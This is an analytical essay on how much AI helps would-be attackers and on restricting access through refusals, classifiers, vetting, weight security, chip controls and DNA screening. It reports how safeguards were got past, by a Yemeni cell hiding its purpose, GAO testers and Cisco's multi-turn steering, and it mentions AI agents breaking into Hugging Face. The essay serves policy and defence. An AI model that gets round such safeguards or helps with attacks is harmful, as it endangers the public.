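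These are shares of successful attacks, which can differ from shares of the people who try. Suppose that 6 of the 30 people who try each year are undeterrable, and that each is only a quarter as likely to succeed as one of the others, perhaps because they are less organized. If the total is still 0.3 successes a year, these six would account for about 0.018 of them. If AI then closed the gap in skill, their successes would rise fourfold, to about 0.07 a year, even if no one's motives changed.

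### Counting the plots that people abandon

Nobody knows what share of potential attackers cannot be deterred, partly because successful deterrence leaves few traces. If someone thinks about an attack, decides it is too risky and tells nobody, researchers have nothing to find. They can most easily study plots that went ahead or that the police broke up, which are the ones deterrence failed to prevent.

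Court files, captured documents and interviews with former members could still show how often people abandoned preparations for an attack because they feared failure or capture. Researchers would have to separate these cases from plots that ended because the members quarrelled, lost interest or chose a gun instead. They would also have to count plots involving weapons of mass harm separately, since people who seek such weapons may respond differently from other terrorists. An undeterrable share of 20% would look plausible or even too high if many of these people gave up after a supplier questioned them or the police visited, but far too low if almost none did. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as Aum's destruction of its best sarin a few months before the subway attack.

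AI companies have some evidence that earlier researchers lacked. They could use their records to measure how often people who ask for help with an attack stop after a refusal, and how often they rephrase the request and try again. But the companies couldn't tell from these records whether someone who stopped had given up or moved to another model.

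## How much does AI help an attacker?

An AI company's refusal to help with an attack makes a difference only if the help would have been useful. Researchers call this usefulness "uplift", meaning how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with other tools such as a search engine. They have measured it by testing models, running experiments with people, and studying cases in which militants, criminals and scientists used AI. The uplift is large on written biology tests, but it was small or absent in the biggest laboratory experiment, at least with the models of mid-2025. AI already gives a great deal of help to hackers, who don't need a laboratory.

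### Exam questions about viruses

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in a virus laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Test-takers must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time on a question with four statements and 0.1% on one with ten.

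Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave this test and several others to ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. Participants alternated between tasks where they could use AI and tasks where they had only the internet. Without AI they scored 5.1% on the virology test, close to what guessing would achieve. With AI they scored 27.7%, while experts with 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, AI raised the novices' score from 10% to 41%, compared with 31% for experts.

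The study also included 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, who did longer tasks that involved programming. Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to get better results. A person who knows little biology may overrule a correct answer or choose the wrong one when two models disagree.

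AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, so they suspect that AI helps novices partly by finding the right source. The result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

AI developers run similar studies before releasing their models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in its 2025 trials on planning to acquire a biological weapon, and that this finding contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But earlier trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with AI and 0.37 without it, though none of the plans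 would have fully worked. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had overtaken scientists with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory problems.

RAND's findings have changed over time. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study in which AI did not significantly improve plans for a biological attack, and a December 2025 one that concluded newer models could guide users through the technical work. The studies used different methods, so better models may explain only part of the difference. All this research judged what people or models wrote, without requiring anyone to make anything.

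### Eight weeks at the bench

In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment should roughly even out differences in talent or motivation between the groups. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

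Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, imitated the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the virus they made was harmless. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

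Four people in the AI group finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, of whom 55% succeeded. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a reduced chance of success) to 2.6.

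Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A trial like this one would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence on whether they doubled a beginner's small chance of finishing.

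The five people who finished without AI were about 7% of their group, and they had no teacher and only eight weeks. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a skill that scientists had thought depended heavily on tacit knowledge passed on by a mentor. This suggests that practice and online videos can replace some of the teaching that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked.

The participants also had advantages an attacker would not have. Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, simplified some tasks, and let them do each task separately. They didn't have to hide what they were doing or make anything dangerous.

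### Why tests and trials disagree

Test scores can exaggerate the danger because the experts who write the questions have already identified the problem, described it in the right technical terms and left out irrelevant details. A beginner with a failed experiment has to do all this before an AI can help, then recognize any bad advice and carry out the rest by hand. In the laboratory trial, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

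Suppose a model answers 60% of well-posed questions correctly, a novice asks the right question half the time, and the novice carries out correct advice successfully half the time. The novice then solves 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15% of problems. Raising the model's accuracy to 90% would increase this only to 22.5%. Helping the novice ask better questions or demonstrating the physical techniques could achieve more. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it. The participants who used AI most did no better than the others at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

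These results also suggest that the trial could understate what AI can do now. Its participants had four hours of AI training and could not study at home. People have since become more used to working with AI, and a determined attacker could practise for months. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic states that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Reassuring results from 2025 are therefore out of date, although the statement is not evidence that current models do provide such help. AI may also take over some of the physical work. Kempkey and colleagues point to laboratory systems that plan chemical experiments,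 run them on robotic equipment and adjust the next experiment based on the results. Few attackers have such equipment, but it would reduce the need for manual laboratory skill.

An attacker may also have some training. Someone with two years of laboratory training can describe a problem properly and notice when an answer makes no sense, so they could probably turn more of a model's knowledge into results than the trial's participants did. The trial therefore better reflects what a beginner could do in 2025, while test scores may better reflect how much help a trained biologist can get.

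### Militants with chatbots

The most detailed evidence about terrorists comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, who studied both main factions of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They told her that the factions used AI to help with weapons, planning, avoiding detection and reviewing missions. ADF Magazine names ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek among the tools, and describes specialized AI units and internal training. One former member recalled foreign trainers gathering senior people in a room and demonstrating a chatbot on a big screen, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

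Juelich's findings contradict the common view that terrorists have been slow and disorganized in adopting AI. A 2025 review that Kempkey and colleagues cite called terrorists' use of AI "ad hoc and experimental". It also found no public case in which generative AI had given terrorists a capability that would have been hard to get in other ways. Juelich's findings do less to challenge that conclusion, because a group can use AI every day for things it could already do.

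It is hard to tell from interviews how much AI improved the group's attacks. Former fighters can describe what they asked and whether they found the answers useful, but they cannot know how the same missions would have gone without AI. One told Juelich that trial and error can kill you, whereas AI gives you accuracy. If so, AI might have saved bomb-makers' lives and time even if the bombs were no deadlier. Juelich accepts that the help may so far be limited to planning and troubleshooting, as Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports. The attacks remained conventional, though some interviewees were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties.

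Small Wars Journal dates most of Juelich's interviews to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says they took place in 2025 and 2026. Either way, the interviewees' involvement had ended by 2024, so they were describing models that are now at least two years old.

People planning attacks alone have also used AI. Kempkey and colleagues list the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion, the New Orleans truck attack and the Palm Springs clinic bombing among the cases of 2025, but found little evidence that AI made such attacks more effective. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", as armed groups adopt widely available tools. A 2026 analysis from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI companies concentrate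 on weapons of mass destruction and rogue AI and pay too little attention to terrorists' everyday use of their products. These views are compatible, because AI could make ordinary terrorism somewhat more effective for years before it helped anyone carry out a catastrophic attack.

### A missile programme with AI engineers

Anthropic's threat report describes a more advanced weapons project by a cell in northern Yemen, most of which the Houthi movement controls. The cell was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, and used the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, to write the software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude did work that would otherwise have required a small team of software engineers.

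The cell test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a working weapon. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the cell got others through by hiding the purpose of the work and dividing it among many sessions. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation software that could run without Claude.

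These people already had rockets and knew how to build them. AI supplied the skill they were missing, which is different from teaching a beginner everything. The Houthis are also not typical non-state actors, since they govern territory and command a large armed force. The case is better evidence of what AI can do for an organized group with engineers and money than for a lone attacker.

### Hacking without hackers

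Real cases show the most uplift in hacking, because it requires no laboratory work. An AI that can write a working program can often run it too. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Some of the criminals seemed to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one of their operations, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours.

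In another case, an operator linked to Russian intelligence used AI agents to check whether security products could detect his malware and to rebuild it when they could. Attackers normally have to spend time and money replacing a tool once defenders learn to recognize it, and the agents greatly reduced both.

In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they organized AI to carry out the stages of an attack, and no longer for their technical skill. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to write malware. That figure covers only users whom Anthropic caught and banned, so it does not show how common AI use is among hackers in general.

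None of these operations killed many people. Stealing data is much easier than causing lasting physical damage, and most criminals have no reason to destroy the systems they profit from. But the cases show that AI can supply enough skill to make an attack succeed, which nobody has yet shown for biological weapons.

### Who asked about biology

Anthropic's report also describes five cases in which working biologists used Claude for research that could support weapons as well as medicine. Several were connected to state programmes, and the company does not claim that they meant harm. The biologists were outside the regions where Anthropic offers its services, so they reached Claude through resellers or disguised connections.

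One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks, but safeguards restricted the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, took about an hour to draft an entire grant application about a family of viruses that includes smallpox. A grant application is far from a weapon, but it requires a hypothesis, an experimental design and a statistical plan, and AI evidently saves trained scientists time on such work.

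None of the five users was a beginner trying to cause an epidemic. This fits the argument that institutions remain the more likely source of a biological catastrophe, but it is weak evidence that beginners are not trying. Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service, and it chose these cases because they were notable. A beginner who gave up after a refusal may have seemed too minor to include.

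### From uplift to expected harm

An attack's expected harm depends on the attempt rate, the success rate and severity, and the evidence differs for each. Kempkey and colleagues considered three ways AI and war could change these factors. They gave their judgements on a British intelligence scale, in which "unlikely" means roughly a 25–35% chance, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%. The table gives the chance that each factor rises, first in the near term and then as AI advances.

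| Route | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with planning | Realistic possibility, then likely | Realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Skills learned in war zones | Unlikely, then unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Low |

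For the first row, they argue that AI, unlike a manual, can answer a plotter's questions, and can do so without another person learning of the plot. For coordination, they think AI might help groups find partners and organize joint operations, but political rivalry and distrust would remain, and nobody has yet seen AI enable a new kind of alliance.

GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* distinguishes two ways AI could help plotters: improving their technical skill and making them harder to detect. In the earlier example, ten groups attempted an attack each decade, 2% succeeded, and each success killed 10,000 people, for an expected 2,000 deaths per decade. Suppose the 2% is the product of a 20% chance of escaping detection and a 10% chance of making the weapon work. If AI makes technical success 1.4 times as likely, as in the trial's estimate for a typical task, expected deaths rise to 2,800. If AI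 also doubles the chance of escaping detection, because plotters no longer need to approach experts, expected deaths rise to 5,600. The effect on detection is the larger of the two in this example, but published trials have measured only the effect on technical skill.

These judgements are part of Kempkey and colleagues' broader case for studying smaller wars, which researchers have neglected. They examined whether such wars, including civil and proxy wars, matter much less for catastrophic risk than great-power war, and found little support for that view. They think smaller wars could plausibly be within a factor of ten of great-power war in importance, but they did not estimate the risk from either, so the comparison is more a reason for further research than a finding.

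One of their reasons is that fighters learn practical skills in war that no AI model or manual can teach. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. After this increase, cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more about drones. Kempkey and colleagues worry about people who combine such experience with AI, but wrote in August 2026 that nobody had yet observed experienced fighters using AI-assisted design. Juelich's study, published a month earlier, describes a similar case involving ordinary explosives, and the Yemeni cell also comes close.

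They also cite figures showing that 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries at war. Nearly all of those deaths came from guns and bombs, so the figure is weak evidence about weapons of mass harm. Aum Shinrikyo got further with such weapons in peaceful Japan than the Islamic State did with an army experienced in war. Experience of war probably matters more for drones and explosives than for engineered diseases, which depend more on access to laboratories and trained biologists.

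### The study that would settle most

The most useful next experiment would repeat Active Site's trial with the best current models and add people who already have a year or two of laboratory training. Researchers would randomly give AI access to half of the beginners and half of the trained participants, and the rest would use only the internet. Everyone would carry out one continuous project with a harmless virus, including choosing equipment and ordering supplies, to include some of the obstacles that the first trial removed.

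Participants should also have much longer than eight weeks. When 7% of people finish without AI, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If a longer project let 30% finish without AI, about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 60%. Four groups of 40 would make 160 people, almost the same number as in the first trial.

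Even a large uplift would not increase the danger by the same factor, because skill is only one of the obstacles to an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. This forecast is uncertain, since experts and superforecasters had greatly overestimated how many participants would finish the first trial, predicting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group.

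The comparison between beginners and trained participants would matter most for policy. If AI helped only trained people, the number of potential attackers would stay fairly small, and laboratories could do much of the vetting. If it helped beginners as much, the number could rise towards the 981,000 capable people in Righetti's scenario, most of whom no laboratory would have vetted.

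## Can access be restricted, and for how long?

If AI can help people whom no laboratory has vetted, someone else has to vet them. Depending on the plan, an attacker may need an AI company's model, a private copy of a model, chips to run it on, or DNA from a commercial supplier. Companies and governments can restrict access to each of these. The restrictions stop different people, and some will last much longer than others.

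### Refusals and filters

Most people use hosted models, which run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can check every request. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a persistent user can sometimes get it to comply anyway. The largest developers therefore also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation. If the conversation turns to a restricted subject, it is blocked or passed to a weaker model.

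These filters also catch many harmless users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the filters blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says company tests had shown that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. That is a stronger claim than the company's threat report made a month later. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier to allow everyday questions about health and schoolwork, and Fable 5 now hands biology questions to the weaker model about 85% less often. It still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it is of little use to professional biologists. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

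Blocking some harmless requests is unavoidable because harmful ones are so rare. Suppose people send 10 million biology questions a day, and 100 of them come from someone planning harm. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 99 harmful questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would still leave about 15,000 a day, or about 150 for every harmful question stopped.

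### Four chatbots and twelve hours

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested four of the most widely used chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced feasible information for planning an attack. Two helped with a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two with an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, deleted information and suspended accounts, but they got past these with common techniques and obtained a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. None of the information was new, but GAO thought the chatbots had compiled in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months.

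GAO's Kevin Walsh concluded that the products are "not fully in the control" of their companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The test supports that, but it is weaker evidence of how much danger the chatbots add. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and could not compare the platforms (MeriTalk, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*). The investigators also filled out the plans from outside sources and their own experience. The saving of weeks or months is GAO's judgement, not a measurement, because nobody tried to make the same plans with a search engine alone. GAO told Anthropic that such a comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope (IBTimes UK, *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror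 Attacks*).

OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. This is encouraging, but a replay cannot show what would happen if the investigators changed their approach after a refusal.

Developers aim their strictest filters at biology and hacking, and GAO tested neither. The technology company Cisco ran a test closer to the catastrophic case. Its researchers tried to get information about biological weapons from 15 models by steering the conversation over about five turns. According to The Next Web, they succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model.

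Even the lowest of these rates gives limited protection if people can keep trying. At 8% per attempt, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after three suspicious attempts, and the person can't open another, the chance is 22%. The value of a refusal therefore depends heavily on whether the company notices repeated attempts and knows who is making them.

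Monitoring of this kind was slow in GAO's test, where one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. A late suspension can still help, because a real attacker would have had to buy materials and prepare, which would have given the police time to act if the company had told them. Other requests may never look suspicious. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, from Homeland Security News Wire, reports that Boko Haram has used leading hosted models since 2023 and that its members asked, among other things, how to jump a motorcycle over a trench. A company cannot reasonably block that question without knowing who is asking.

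### Checking the safeguards before release

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had warned that no generative AI system was immune to misuse and that safeguards need continuous work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a good example. The non-profit tested OpenAI's newest flagship model in the weeks before its release on 17 November, with the classifiers switched off to see whether the model would refuse by itself. On a test about evading DNA suppliers' checks, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this on 30 October, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

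The versions with classifiers switched on had refused every request from the start, so ordinary users would have faced a working safeguard even without the repair. But the model's own refusals make a large difference when the classifiers fail. Suppose the classifiers miss one dangerous request in 50. If the model refuses 98% of requests, and the two layers fail independently, one request in 2,500 gets through. If the model refuses only 2.1%, about one in 51 does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this layering defence in depth. Real layers are not fully independent, since a disguise that gets a request past one may also get it past the other.

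The Belfer Center describes safeguards on frontier models in the United States as mostly voluntary, so an attacker can look for the company with the weakest ones.

### Fewer refusals for people who prove who they are

Developers have tried to reduce the burden on legitimate users through trusted access programmes, which give less restricted models to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. These programmes are most advanced in cybersecurity, because security staff often have to do what attackers do.

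OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak with two tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, applicants need a paid account, a physical security key and an identity check that includes a government ID. Even then, the newest models keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. Daybreak Red is for organizations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. OpenAI's strongest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

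Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar three-tier scheme, and individuals can again apply only for the lowest tier. The company reviews applicants for the highest tier together with the US government. It weighs the risk that an organization would pass on its access or be forced to, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By default, it keeps members' data to monitor for misuse.

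OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, on 30 October to approved organizations only. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains that it has the same weights as the public model, GPT-6 Astra, and differs only in what it will answer and who can use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%, so even the public model answered about 70%. These questions are not requests to build a weapon, which OpenAI says both models refuse.

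Google has run narrower schemes. It first offered its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, to selected "trusted testers". Google DeepMind gives the parameters of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, to academics who apply to use them non-commercially, presumably in part to protect a commercial product.

These schemes work best against anonymous users and people with no institution behind them. They would also hinder the biologists in Anthropic's threat report who reached Claude through resellers. But they also restrict legitimate users who look like outsiders, such as a freelance security researcher, who cannot get the higher tiers at either company, or a small laboratory without the staff to meet the conditions. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access in October, but Infobae says the plan is for American universities.

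Vetting is much less effective against insiders. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would probably have passed, since OpenAI has a separate government route for uses that include biodefence. Customers must restrict access to authorized users and have qualified people review the results before relying on them in experiments, which would at least create records and possible witnesses.

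### Stealing the weights

All these controls depend on the developer alone holding the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. Anyone with a copy can run the model without filters, monitoring or identity checks, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

A 2024 RAND study led by Sella Nevo listed 38 ways to attack a developer's model weights and introduced the five-level security scale. Level 1 should keep out amateurs, and level 3 should keep out criminal syndicates and most insiders. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new security measures were aimed at non-state attackers and not at the most sophisticated states. If that is typical, leading companies can probably keep out a terrorist group but not a major intelligence service.

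One helpful defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the servers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need almost 12 days at one megabyte a second, giving security staff much longer to notice. The limit has little effect on ordinary users, since the text a model sends them is tiny by comparison.

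Gekker and colleagues rank two further defences among the ten most important priorities in AI security: hardware that protects the weights while the model is running, and a tamper-resistant module to hold them. They also want governments to share classified intelligence with AI companies and to help pay for protection that no company could justify commercially. Another priority is to study how an AI might attack the computers that host it. Such an attack seemed more remote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to escape its own test environments to find the weak points.

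How widely a stolen frontier model spreads depends on who stole it. A government would have good reason to keep it secret, so the number of people able to misuse it might hardly change. A criminal gang might sell copies, and an employee who believed that everyone should have the model might publish it. Someone can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. OpenAI says that distillation attempts are increasing. Distillation loses some of the original's ability, but it needs only an account, so the monitoring and identity checks that hinder attackers also help to protect the model from copying.

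### After a model is public

Many developers deliberately publish their models' weights, which gives everyone the same access a thief would gain. The safeguards described so far then no longer restrict anyone, and a modest amount of further training can usually remove the model's refusals.

Restricting access to hosted models offers protection for roughly as long as open models take to catch up. In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are still some months behind the best closed ones, though the size of the lag depends on the measure. In November 2024 Epoch AI put it at about a year. In October 2025, using a broader index of abilities, it found an average of about three months. The UK's AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months in December 2025. These are mostly averages over general tests, and the lag in a particular dangerous skill could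 be shorter or longer.

A rough calculation shows what such a lag would mean for hacking. If the trend before Claude Mythos Preview had continued, closed models would have matched its ability to write exploits around November 2026. An open model would have followed around February 2027 with a three-month lag, or around November 2027 with a one-year lag. Defenders would therefore have had 10 to 19 months from the announcement of Mythos in April, which is long enough to repair a lot of software but not to replace old hospital equipment across a country.

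Developers could make open models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats and about as well as the others on everything else. They resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text, about a couple of thousand books, while safeguards added after training usually fail much sooner.

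Filtering dangerous material out of training data is the most promising way to protect a model that anyone can alter, but it has a large gap, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Larger models may also work out some of what the filter removed, and the filtered models, at 6.9 billion parameters, are small by the standards of 2026. Filtering works better on knowledge than on skill. A developer can leave out papers on a few dangerous viruses, but a model that has learned to write and repair good software has learned most of what it needs to find flaws in it. Filtering also makes models less useful to biologists in the fields where they study the worst diseases. And it does nothing about models that are already public, or about developers who choose not to filter.

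### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights think that restricting them would be a mistake even if it worked for a while. Well over a thousand people signed a 2023 statement, organized by Mozilla, which argued that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can examine it. Independent researchers can study how an open model works internally, repeat each other's experiments and find faults that its developer missed or chose not to disclose. *Deep Ignorance* itself depended on researchers being able to train and alter models freely.

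A second argument is that if three or four companies control the best models, they and their governments decide who may use them. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for every customer after an order about foreign nationals, which gave people outside the United States a concrete reason to want a model that nobody can switch off. Competition also brings prices down. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. The CDC researchers whom Claude turned away during an outbreak could have kept working with an open model, though perhaps a less capable one.

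Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models on security grounds in 2024. He expected that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off bad actors. He also thought that foreign spies would steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly deny access to friendly countries, small businesses and universities. A year later he wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

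In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked critics to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond what people could already do with the internet and other tools. They found that most studies of misuse had not done this. The complaint was fair in 2024, when models added little danger, and the GAO test shows that it still applies to some research. But a model's marginal risk can change after release if somebody discovers a better way to use it.

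Zuckerberg's argument about computing power is strongest for hacking, where a defender with a thousand times more chips can search its own code for flaws before an attacker does. It is weaker for disease, where defenders need masks and vaccines as well as computing power. This suggests judging each open release by what the model can do. A model that is excellent at writing software but weak in virology could be worth publishing, even if one with the opposite strengths is not.

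### Chips

Governments can also restrict the hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, although it has several times changed which chips the rule covers. Enforcement is difficult. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate.

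A location check would make smuggling easier to detect. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

**greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

If a chip's reply to a server takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of that server. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive faster than physics allows. A chip licensed for Singapore but moved to another continent would fail the test. Nvidia developed software for such checks in 2025 but left it to customers to install. Buyers dislike the idea partly because they fear that a chip that reports its location might also contain a way to switch it off.

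These measures work against large projects because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. If a model needs 10^26 operations, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full rated speed would finish in 12 days, while eight would take about 400 years. A government that loses track of a few hundred chips therefore loses little control over who can train such a model.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, fits on a single server with eight high-end AI chips. In 2025, such a server cost about $250,000 to buy or roughly $20 an hour to rent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released that year, needs only one such chip. Export controls cannot track hardware in such small quantities, and a malicious renter would be hard to spot among the thousands of customers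 doing ordinary work.

Chip controls therefore help against individuals only indirectly. They may delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone by slowing the companies that publish strong open models. China's open models would presumably be closer to the frontier if their developers could buy chips without limits. But the controls also slow much harmless research, and they give Chinese companies a strong incentive to find methods that need less hardware, which would eventually help small groups too.

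### Ordering DNA

An attacker who uses a capable model to plan a physical attack rather than a cyberattack still needs materials. For many biological projects, the easiest place to restrict access is the company that makes DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence, the company's software compares it with a list of dangerous ones, and if there is a match, a person checks who the customer is and why they want it. When the software flags a harmless order, a legitimate scientist has to wait, and the company has to pay staff to review it.

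AI has made it harder for DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Protein-design programs can change much of a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its shape and therefore its function. In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used freely available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins. They ran the sequences through four of the screening programs that DNA suppliers use, and some of the programs missed many of the altered versions.

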